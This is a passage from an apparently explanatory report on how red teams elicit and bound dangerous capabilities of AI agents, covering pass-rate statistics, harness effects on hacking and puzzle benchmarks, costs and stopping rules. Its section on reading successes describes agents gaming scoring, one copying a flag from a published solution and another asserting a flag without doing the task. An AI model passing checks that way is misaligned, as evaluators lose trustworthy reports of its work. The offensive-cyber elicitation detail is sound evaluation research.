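A small first round can also pick the wrong winner. If one combination truly passes 50% of runs and another 40%, and each gets 50 runs, the weaker one will score higher about one time in seven. For a safety test, this error is worse than the winner's curse because it makes the model look less capable than it is. The red team can reduce the risk by giving each of the best two or three combinations more runs in the second round. Picking the winner from those scores brings back the winner's curse on a smaller scale. With two equally good finalists and 200 runs each, the higher score will be about 2 points too high on average.

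If the red team counts a task as passed when at least one of the combinations passes it, it should say so. If five combinations each have an independent 40% chance on every task, at least one will pass 92% of the time. That is the success rate for five attempts, not the pass rate of the best combination.

### What a run of failures can establish

The agent will fail some of the most worrying tasks on every try, but this doesn't mean that it can't do them. If it has a chance *p* of passing on each try, it will fail all *n* independent tries with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. If the agent fails all 30 of 30 tries, the bound is 9.5%.

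The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of tries, which gives 10% here. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal 1983 discussion of why seeing no events doesn't justify concluding that there is no risk. The rule has since become standard in medicine, where a new operation may have had no complications so far. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies it to AI safety tests and notes that laboratories already have the data they need to report such bounds.

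At a success rate of 9.5%, an outsider who can try 20 times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures.

| Failures in a row, no successes | Highest success rate compatible with them | Chance of at least one success in 20 more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
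| 1,170 | 0.3% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the agent's true rate may well be zero. But an evaluator who relies only on failed attempts needs more than a thousand of them to rule out success by an attacker with 20 tries.

The same method gives an upper limit when the agent sometimes succeeds. Two successes in 30 tries is a rate of 6.7%, but is compatible with a true rate of up to 19.5%.

The bound applies to a single task only if all 30 tries were on that task. If the agent fails one try on each of 30 different tasks, the result only bounds its average success rate across tasks of that kind, and it might still pass a few such tasks every time.

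### When the attacker can try again

The 86% figure assumes that the 20 tries are independent, and repeated tries at one task often aren't. If the agent lacks knowledge that the task requires, it will fail every try for the same reason. Suppose the agent has a 9.5% success rate because it always beats about one target in ten and never beats the others. Then 20 tries at one target give the same 9.5% chance of success as one try.

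Two sets of results for Kimi K2.5 on SkillsBench suggest how large this effect can be. Kimi passed 21.8% of runs without skills in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If every task were equally hard, three tries would give it a 52% chance of passing each one at least once. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Kimi had three tries at nearly the same tasks and passed 34.1% of them at least once. The comparison is rough because the two teams had different set-ups, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain all of it. A red team should therefore run each task several times, calculate the chance of at least one success for each task, and then average the results. Putting the overall pass rate into the formula would exaggerate the benefit of retrying.

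A shared cause has the opposite effect when a task has several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step task where each step succeeds at a rate *r* when tested alone. If the steps are independent, an agent with one try at each completes both with probability *r²*, which is 1% when *r* is 10%. If a hidden factor makes the agent either succeed at both steps or fail at both, the probability is 10%.

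Their main concern is how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Evaluators often test a long attack one step at a time, starting the agent from a prepared position at each step, because full successes are too rare to measure. In an invented example, an attack has four steps, the agent has a 10% chance of success on each try at a step, and the attacker can make 20 such tries in total. The attacker has a 0.15% chance of completing the attack if every failure sends them back to the beginning, but a 13% chance, almost ninety times as high, if they keep their progress.

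The same record of failures can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a test with ten failures and no successes at each of four steps. The evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the risk of a completed attack stays at or below 1% for 169 tries if failure erases all progress, but for only 10 tries if it erases none. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in a real attack than it did from the prepared positions, which the test can't verify.

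The red team has to decide which of these situations matches the threat. The table gives some illustrative cases.

| Attack | What a failed try costs | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a flaw in a program copied to the attacker's own computer | Computing time only | Chance of at least one success within the budget |
| Breaking into one closely watched network | Possibly the whole attack, if defenders notice | Success rate on the first try |
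| Breaking into any one of a thousand similar companies | One target out of a thousand | First-try rate at each company, then the chance of at least one success |
| A long intrusion in which the attacker keeps access between steps | One try at the current step | Chance of finishing all steps with progress kept |

The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when the goal is to open a locked file and much harder when it is to design an untested chemical process. The calculations assume that the attacker repeats the same method each time, but a determined attacker may improve the skills between tries.

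AI developers count attempts in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how they report safety tests. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each scored over 30 attempts, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. A score of zero means something different in each case, so a red team should record how many tasks it used and how many times it ran each one.

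### Reading the successes

Even a carefully calculated score can include successes that don't show the ability under test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 hacking exercises. The agent proves that it has broken into a system by submitting hidden text called a flag, and the usual scoring checks only whether the flag is correct.

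Agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the transcript showed the agent carrying out an attack that led to the flag. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these flags were exposed, so the agent could read them without an attack, and only 17 came from memory or from looking up the answer.

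In one run, the agent couldn't connect to the target, so it went to the exercise organisers' public code repository, found the published solution and copied the flag from it. In another, the agent failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse, said the exercise was "well-known", and produced the flag without running anything. The scoring counted both runs as successes.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a visible attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 points. That rule is too strict for a ceiling test, because working out a flag by reasoning is a real ability. By their figures, agents succeeded in 76% of usable attempts under the ordinary count, about 64% after removing unsupported flags, and about 55% under the strict rule.

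An evaluator can't reduce every score by a standard amount instead of reading transcripts, because the unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on one set of exercises to 31% on another. A keyword search doesn't work either. Milner and colleagues built one that checked the command that first revealed the flag, and it marked 28.2% of the successes with a visible attack as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command, such as one that lists the readable text in a program, can be part of a proper analysis or a way to read an exposed flag.

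An AI model can do much of the transcript reading. Milner and colleagues had Claude and GPT models label each transcript, and human reviewers settled the cases where the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Security researchers then judged 92 of the results without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine successes and 86.7% of the labels for successes in which the agent read the flag from the target without a demonstrated attack. For a ceiling test, people should still read the transcripts of successes on the most dangerous tasks, since there are usually few of them and each one can change the conclusion.

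The reader should ask whether the same actions would have worked against a real target. Using a password left in a readable file is legitimate because real companies leave passwords in files, but using a file that contains the answer to the exercise isn't, because no real target has one.

A skill can also let an agent pass a task without showing much ability, since the agent may only have to start a powerful script. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test whose harness made all the important decisions. Seven different models submitted identical answers, and invented records scored as well as correct ones because the scoring checked only their form. The red team can check whether a skill's script does the task by itself by running it without an agent. If the script passes, an outsider who has it doesn't need the model for that task,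 and the pass is weak evidence of what the model adds.

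## How often later teams have beaten the evaluators

The best evidence of under-elicitation comes from cases where another team ran the same model on the same tasks and did much better. Most involve hacking exercises, but the most recent involves puzzle games.

These cases show how large the shortfall can be, but not how often it occurs, because teams that fail to beat a published score rarely write a paper about it. Contests for outsiders, which the next section covers, could give a fairer count, since the organiser also sees the failed entries. The later teams changed the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and what the harness let the model remember, but they didn't use skill folders. A skill can supply instructions and scripts, but it can't restore memory that the harness throws away.

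### Project Naptime

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) includes tests of whether a model can find and trigger memory errors in small programs. It reported that no model did very well and that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But the test gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single answer in a fixed format, without letting it run anything or write out its reasoning.

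Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, considered this unrealistically hard, because human researchers make a guess, test it and try again. Their harness, Naptime, gives the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of whether it has succeeded. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps.

They announced that the top score had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests, where 1.00 means a full pass on every task. Other papers repeat these figures, but they compare Meta's published scores with the results of 20 attempts in Naptime. The 0.24 isn't even from the same model, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's prompt up to 20 times, which allows a fairer comparison. These are their scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

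| Tests | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, after repairs | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, Naptime greatly improved results even with a single attempt. On the memory corruption tests, it barely helped with one attempt but helped a lot with 20. Some of those tasks had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. Once Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's advantage at 20 attempts fell from 34 points to 23.

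Naptime's own scores could also be improved. Like Meta's prompt, Glazunov and Brand's first prompt didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw in the program. Adding one sentence that stated this goal raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflow tests from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. Doubling the number of steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the memory corruption tests from about 0.6 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand write that they hadn't searched extensively for the best settings.

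### Palisade Research and the high-school hacking exercises

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises from a high-school competition. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind later reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and the team that built EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools, reported 72 of 100. Then Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), using ordinary prompting, standard tools and up to five attempts per task.

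Only part of the rise from 40% to 95% comes from better elicitation, because the models and the set of tasks also changed. GPT-4 scored 40% on all 100 tasks. GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plans, scored 95% on the 85 tasks left after the team removed those it considered unsolvable. On those 85 tasks, GPT-4o in the original design solved 26 with one attempt and 43 with ten. In Palisade's best design, with GPT-4o also writing the plans, it solved 79 with five attempts, which the team rounds down to 92%. The fairest measure of the gain is therefore the rise from 43 tasks to 79, with half as many attempts.

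The original design allowed the agent ten actions per task, showed it only its last five actions, and cut each result to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues gave the agent its full history, longer results and up to 30 turns. They also installed the programs that the agent kept trying to use, and had the model reason before each action. Removing any one of these improvements from the best version lowered its score by 3 to 8 tasks, but it still solved more than 70 of the 85 because the improvements overlap. Even GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, solved 71 in the improved harness when o1-preview did the planning, far more than GPT-4o solved in the original one.

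Palisade's lead over EnIGMA is probably smaller than the gap between their reported percentages. If the 15 excluded tasks were also impossible for EnIGMA, its 72 successes are 85% of the remaining tasks, ten points behind Palisade.

Some of the successes may also have come from memory. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two, which they interpret as a sign that the tasks were easy. In another run, the agent used a web address that it hadn't been shown and that belonged to a different task. They suspect that part of the benchmark was in the models' training data but consider the improvement genuine. Memory can't easily explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4o had the same training in both designs.

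### What $36 of computing can add

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with a little computing power and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with public weights, and split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing. The agent passed 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. Eight hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, raised the success rate by more than 40% and cost less than $36.

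The 40% improvement is relative to the baseline, so it means a rise from 58% to at least 81%, or about 23 percentage points. The baseline was scored on one attempt per task, while the largest gains were measured by counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The budget was enough for up to 33 plain attempts per task, so part of the improvement comes from retrying.

Retrying worked better when the model learned from its failures than when it simply repeated the task. After each failed attempt, the model read the record and wrote advice for the next one on what to stop doing and what to try. The budget allowed 15 rounds of this. The advice is close to a skill that a model writes for one task. Wei and colleagues looked at seven earlier evaluations, including two by OpenAI and Anthropic and one by the UK and US government institutes. Five of them gave the agent repeated attempts,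 but none let it improve its instructions between attempts.

An attacker with only one chance at a target has fewer options. They can allow more turns per attempt, but extra turns stopped helping after about 40. They can also fine-tune the model on its own successes, which took 7.1 of the eight hours, or have it redesign its own workflow using the development tasks. Wei and colleagues conclude that on a small budget, the main danger comes from methods that need repeated attempts.

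### METR's smaller gain

METR, formerly ARC Evals, found much less room for improvement in 2024. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it hadn't used while building its agents. The tasks included programming, server repair, web research and a few hacking exercises. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and by that point more tokens had stopped helping.

| Set-up | Success rate |
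|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's later training, in a basic harness | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in June 2023, in a basic harness | 30% ± 6 |
| The June 2023 model with METR's best tools and prompts | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training, the training done after the main run, added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR then revised the prompts, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and trained another model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes added 8 points, which isn't statistically significant, and the real gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

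This is reassuring for evaluators of finished products, because the model customers receive already includes the developer's post-training. Without the weights, an outsider can make only the kinds of changes that produced METR's 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once it has been competently trained to act as an agent.

METR also expected "substantial headroom" to remain. Its tasks weren't especially dangerous, and dangerous tasks may differ more from what OpenAI had trained the model to do. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out many obvious techniques. But it had chosen tasks that its agents sometimes passed, which may exaggerate the differences between set-ups.

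### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

The AI Security Institute's estimate that elicitation is worth five to twenty times the training compute matches the findings of Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare techniques that improve different skills, such as using a calculator and answering factual questions, they converted each improvement into the extra training compute a developer would need to get the same result.

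Davidson and colleagues estimate a technique's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to reach the same score without the technique. If matching the improved model would take five times as much training compute, the gain is 5.

They ran no experiments, but searched published results for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on factual questions, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so on those tasks the technique helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the estimates are lower bounds of this kind.

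Most of the surveyed techniques were worth more than 5 times the computing power, and some were worth more than 20 times, so the 20 in "five to twenty times" is not an upper limit. These figures also describe individual techniques on the tests they suit best. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Giving a model a few solved examples was worth more than 26 times the computing power on one set of language tests, but only about twice on two others.

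Most of these results also come from models with little or no post-training as agents. Developers now build many of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their products. An evaluator who starts with a modern agent already has much of that gain, so the figure is a poor guide to how much more a later team will find. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, they found smaller gains.

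### Comparing harnesses in 2026

A comparison planned in advance gives a better idea of how often the harness matters, because the researcher reports the result either way. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the main predictions before testing five models in three harnesses. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used its two easier levels, with three attempts at each question.

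The baseline harness alternates between reasoning and acting, another writes a full plan before carrying it out, and the last uses the model as planner, actor and reviewer. At the harder of the two levels, the best and worst harnesses differed by about 10 points or more for four of the five models.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, 28 points. It scored 56% in the baseline harness and 84% with the three roles. Those scores leave out runs that failed because of a software fault between Anthropic's service and the test software. When Starace counts those runs as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points. Even identical harnesses would show some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, so a difference that small may be noise.

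Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but at the harder level, Opus depended on it at least as much as the two smaller Claude models did. The best harness also differed between models. The harness that plans first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest score of any combination at the harder level, 86%, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its lowest score at the easier level, 23%.

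The design has two weaknesses. The baseline had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may explain some of the difference. That matters little for an upper bound, because an outsider can change the tools as well as the structure. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which a ceiling test shouldn't do.

Gaps tend to be smaller when both harnesses are competent. *From Evidence to Action*, a 2026 study of how agents fail, compared each model family's own harness with the AI Security Institute's Inspect on 570 cases. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the results were consistent with no difference in average success. But Qwen succeeded on 75 cases only in its own harness and on 59 others only in Inspect. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each case had only three runs, but an average can hide tasks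 that the agent passes in only one harness. An evaluator worried about a few dangerous tasks should therefore compare results task by task.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) found on several benchmarks that the choice of harness can also change which model looks stronger. Later teams don't always do better than the first. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) attributes teams' difficulty in reproducing published agent scores mostly to a poor fit between model and harness. In METR's experiment, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. An outsider who downloads a popular harness may get less from the model than the evaluator did.

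### A general-purpose agent against specialised ones

An outsider may not need a specialised harness. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three agents for web security and ran them with GPT-5 on 30 exercises that have no official public solutions. One was a single agent, one added a reviewer, and one added a reviewer and a planner. They also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5. All four solved 19 of the 30.

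The tied scores were counted differently. Each of the three specialised agents had three runs at every exercise, and one success was enough. Claude Code had only one run, because the team kept reaching its usage limit. The specialised agents solved between 15 and 18 exercises in an average run, so Claude Code did slightly better on equal terms. It also used a different model, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the harness.

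Adding a planner and reviewer made the agents more consistent but didn't raise the number of exercises they could solve. The single agent solved 12 exercises in all three runs, and the version with the added roles did so for 16. The average cost per exercise fell from $0.90 to $0.59. The choice of model mattered more, since the single agent solved only 9 exercises with the older GPT-4.1.

The result of 19 does not establish a ceiling. Other teams have reported near-human success on such exercises, though Bouchari and colleagues note that those teams released too little for anyone to check. The specialised agents also shared a short, general prompt and had no expert-written skills, so the study measures the effect of extra roles but not of expert knowledge.

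### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions. Scores depend on how many moves the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory-management features.

Those are the best scores in each harness, and they come from different reasoning settings. At the same "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the harness with OpenAI's features, a gap of 45 points. At "low", the gap was 80 points. Even at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, which is higher than its best score in the standard harness. Runs with those features also cost less at every setting.

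OpenAI had already identified the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of deleting its oldest moves. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

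OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so this isn't a case of experts finding a hidden ability. The standard harness gave the model less than an ordinary customer gets. ARC Prize uses the same minimal interface for every model so that it can compare models from different companies. That is sensible for ranking models, but it is a poor way to estimate the most a model can do.

Mixing up the two purposes also distorts comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score on the standard harness is 62.7%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may come from different games.

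### What separates large gains from small ones

The last column of the table puts the cases on a common scale by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as half. Where a model had several attempts, both scores account for that.

| Test and model | Earlier or weaker set-up | Better set-up | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 100% | 80 | 100% |
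| Memory corruption after repairs, GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 55% | 23 | 34% |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 51% | 93% | 42 | 86% |
| METR's tasks, GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 8 | 11% |
| GAIA's harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 28 | 64% |
| GAIA's harder level, GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | 6 | 25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at "high" | 55% | 99.9% | 45 | Nearly 100% |

A weak first harness best explains the largest gains. Meta's test allowed no tools or reasoning, the original InterCode-CTF agent could see little of its own work, and the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning. METR, which gained little, started with a command line, a large token limit and a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. An evaluator can find most of these handicaps by reading transcripts. But removing them isn't always enough, since Starace's baseline for Opus, a standard loop with a browser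 and a command line, still scored at least 14 points below the best harness.

The evidence that unfamiliar subjects leave more room for improvement is weaker. METR suspected this but didn't test it. It is consistent with the SkillsBench task on hedge funds' filings, where the agent lacked a few facts about a database. The ARC-AGI-3 games are unfamiliar by design, but the improvement there came from changing the harness. The hacking cases are a poor test because models' training data includes a lot of material about such exercises. An evaluator working on an obscure industrial system should probably expect other teams who know that system well to improve on its results by more than these studies suggest.

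Saturated tests can understate the shortfall. A model that already passes 85% of the tasks can gain at most 15 percentage points, however much better the new harness is. When the better set-up scores close to 100%, as with Astra, the test can't show how well the model could do on harder tasks. Turtayev and colleagues recommended moving to harder exercises after their agent solved nearly all of InterCode-CTF.

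A model can also be too weak to benefit from a better harness. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime, with 20 attempts each. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models can't reliably chain the many tool calls that Naptime requires. Old test results are therefore a poor guide to new models, which may gain a great deal from a harness that barely helped the previous generation.

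## Cost, when to stop, and checks by a second team

An evaluator can nearly always raise an agent's score by doing more work. How much work to do depends on what it costs, how much time the evaluator has with the model, and whether another team could still do better.

### What a ceiling test costs

Skilled people are a large part of the cost. In late 2024, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, began paying outsiders to build test tasks and harnesses. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development on a successful task. At that rate, three experts writing skills for a week would cost £12,000 to £24,000. Hiring ten professionals, the number in the EU Code's actor profile, for three months (about 5,200 hours) would cost £520,000 to £1.04 million.

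Model usage costs little for one attempt but a lot for a full test. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt at a hacking task, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI, paid up to $20 per attempt for most hard challenges and nearly $100 for a few.

Suppose a red team has five skill sets and two harnesses. In each harness, it tests every set with and without force-loading, plus one condition with no skills, which makes 22 combinations. With three attempts at each of 40 tasks, the comparison takes 2,640 attempts and costs about $26,000. Refining each skill set beforehand over ten rounds of 120 attempts would add $60,000. A lower token limit would save money but hide some abilities, because agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose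 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Held-out tasks can cost more than the model usage, and a team that revises its skills after the final test needs new tasks. AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each task it accepted, or £120,000 to £600,000 for 40 tasks. The team can use its tasks for longer if someone outside the writing team reads the held-out transcripts, as long as nothing that person learns reaches the writers.

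The evaluator often can't get more time with the model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access lets evaluators design their own tests, fix bugs and run everything again, but it takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release.

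METR had only about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and ran out of time. It reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do. The models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the harness had raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Each of these was a reason to expect that more work would raise the score.

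A team can save some of its access time by writing and testing skills on the developer's previous model. It can then spend its days with the new model reading transcripts and revising the skills where the new model behaves differently.

### Spending what the outsider could spend

The simplest stopping rule is to stop once the evaluator has spent as much as the outsider could. The evaluator can set the amount in advance from the actor profile, and anyone with the records can check that the money was spent. Zhang warns that tests with trivial budgets may systematically underestimate what actors with moderate or large budgets can do. For organised groups, Zhang suggests testing over several sessions, with several people dividing the work.

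A budget in dollars also has to allow for falling prices. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), whose company makes a hacking agent called CAI, claim in *Cybersecurity AI* that their model cut the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 8.4 billion tokens instead of 168 million. This is a vendor's claim, and a cheaper model may be weaker, but an evaluator who budgets only for today's prices will underestimate what the same outsider can afford next year.

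Under the earlier person-weeks model, an evaluator who matches the outsiders' labour has only an even chance of finding the best skill set, so matching their labour works better as a minimum than as a reason to stop.

### Waiting for the curve to flatten

An evaluator can also keep going until more effort no longer raises the score. Effort can mean tokens per attempt or rounds of work on the skills, and plotting the score against each gives a separate curve.

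AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. In the hacking tests, success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token limit doubled. Such a curve can look flat over a small increase in tokens while it is still rising. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 40 to 45 million tokens adds only about half a point, while going from 40 to 80 million adds 3. The evaluator should therefore measure the gain from doubling the limit.

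The number of tokens at which scores level off depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. On Terminal-Bench, scores were still rising at ten times the tokens that public tests usually allow. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

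Newer models also make better use of large token budgets, so a limit that was generous for the last model may be too low for the next. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, treats a raw score as adequate when extra spending barely changes it. When extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to take the spending into account.

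AISI and Irregular suggest another way to choose the limit, which is to find where the *cost per success* is lowest. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to fall at first, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rise, because long attempts include many that have already gone wrong. Here is an invented example:

| Token limit | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
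|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million | $2 | 8% | $25 |
| 50 million | $10 | 20% | $50 |

The lowest cost per success is at 10 million tokens, but the highest success rate is at 50 million. An outsider with $10 who can retry freely should make five attempts at the lower limit, which give a 34% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. An outsider who gets only one attempt should use the higher limit. For a task like The Last Ones, which no model finished on fewer than 30 million tokens, 10-million-token attempts would probably fail no matter how many were made. The 10-million-token limit is useful for estimating what an attack costs, but a ceiling test should include the 50-million-token limit.

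### A curve that flattens and then jumps

The curve for work on the skills is harder to trust. In an invented example, a team writes skills for finding flaws in programs and runs the agent on validation tasks after each round of revisions.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 20% | 34% | 43% | 47% | 49% | 50% | 50% | 68% | 73% | 74% |

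For seven rounds, the team improves its instructions for reading a program's code. Before round 8, a new colleague writes a skill with a script that runs the program in a debugger, and the score rises by 18 points. A team that stops when two rounds together add no more than one point would have stopped after round 7 and reported 50%. The plateau showed only that the team had run out of ways to improve its code-reading approach. The score levels off again near 74%, and the team can't tell from the scores whether another jump would follow.

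Random variation makes the curve even less reliable. With 120 attempts per round, a score near 50% will typically be off by 4 or 5 points. The curve can therefore look flat while the skills are slowly improving, or appear to rise when nothing has changed.

Naptime's debugger, OpenAI's memory settings and several other gains in the previous section came from changes like the one in round 8. A team can look for such changes on purpose by setting aside part of its budget for a different approach before the first one stops improving. Two people could start from the same tasks with different harnesses and compare notes only after several rounds.

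METR's rule is to continue until the team has dealt with the fixable failures and the biggest remaining causes of failure, which it judges from transcripts instead of scores. The rule might have helped the team in the example, because by round 7 the transcripts would show the agent guessing at what a program does without running it. But the team would have to recognise that a tool could fix this and that it wasn't a limit of the model. A team may also lose access before it can satisfy the rule, as METR did with o1. The score is then a lower bound, however many days the team worked.

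To combine these rules, the evaluator should spend at least the outsider's budget, and continue past it while the score still rises with each doubling of the token limit or the transcripts still show fixable failures. These rules don't determine exactly how much is enough. Google DeepMind's safety researchers called that an open question in 2025, and AISI is still working out how to define a "minimum informative budget" for tokens alone.

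### What a second team can add

If a second team tries hard to raise the score and fails, that is better evidence of a ceiling than a flat curve from the first team, because the second team has different habits and ideas. The evidence is weak if the second team had little time, poor access or no reason to want a higher score.

The evaluator must decide whether to show the second team the first team's skills. Starting from existing skills saves time but may lead the second team to repeat the first team's approach. If the teams work separately, the evaluator can use the overlap between their discoveries to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

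Suppose the first team finds 12 changes that raise the score and the second finds 10. If 8 changes are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the teams have found 14 of them. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40, and the teams have found 19. The method assumes that every change is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. A small overlap is therefore a clear sign that the teams have missed many changes, but a large one is only weak evidence that they have found most of them.

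Once the teams have compared lists, they can combine their skills and continue. A record of failed ideas helps at this stage. Researchers at the AI Security Institute report negative results from elicitation experiments as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

A team testing skills needs less access than one studying a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, from sending prompts and reading replies to full access to the weights. The lowest level is enough to run skills if the developer removes refusals and sets rate limits high enough for hundreds of attempts. Seeing the model's private reasoning also helps the team tell a refusal from a real failure.

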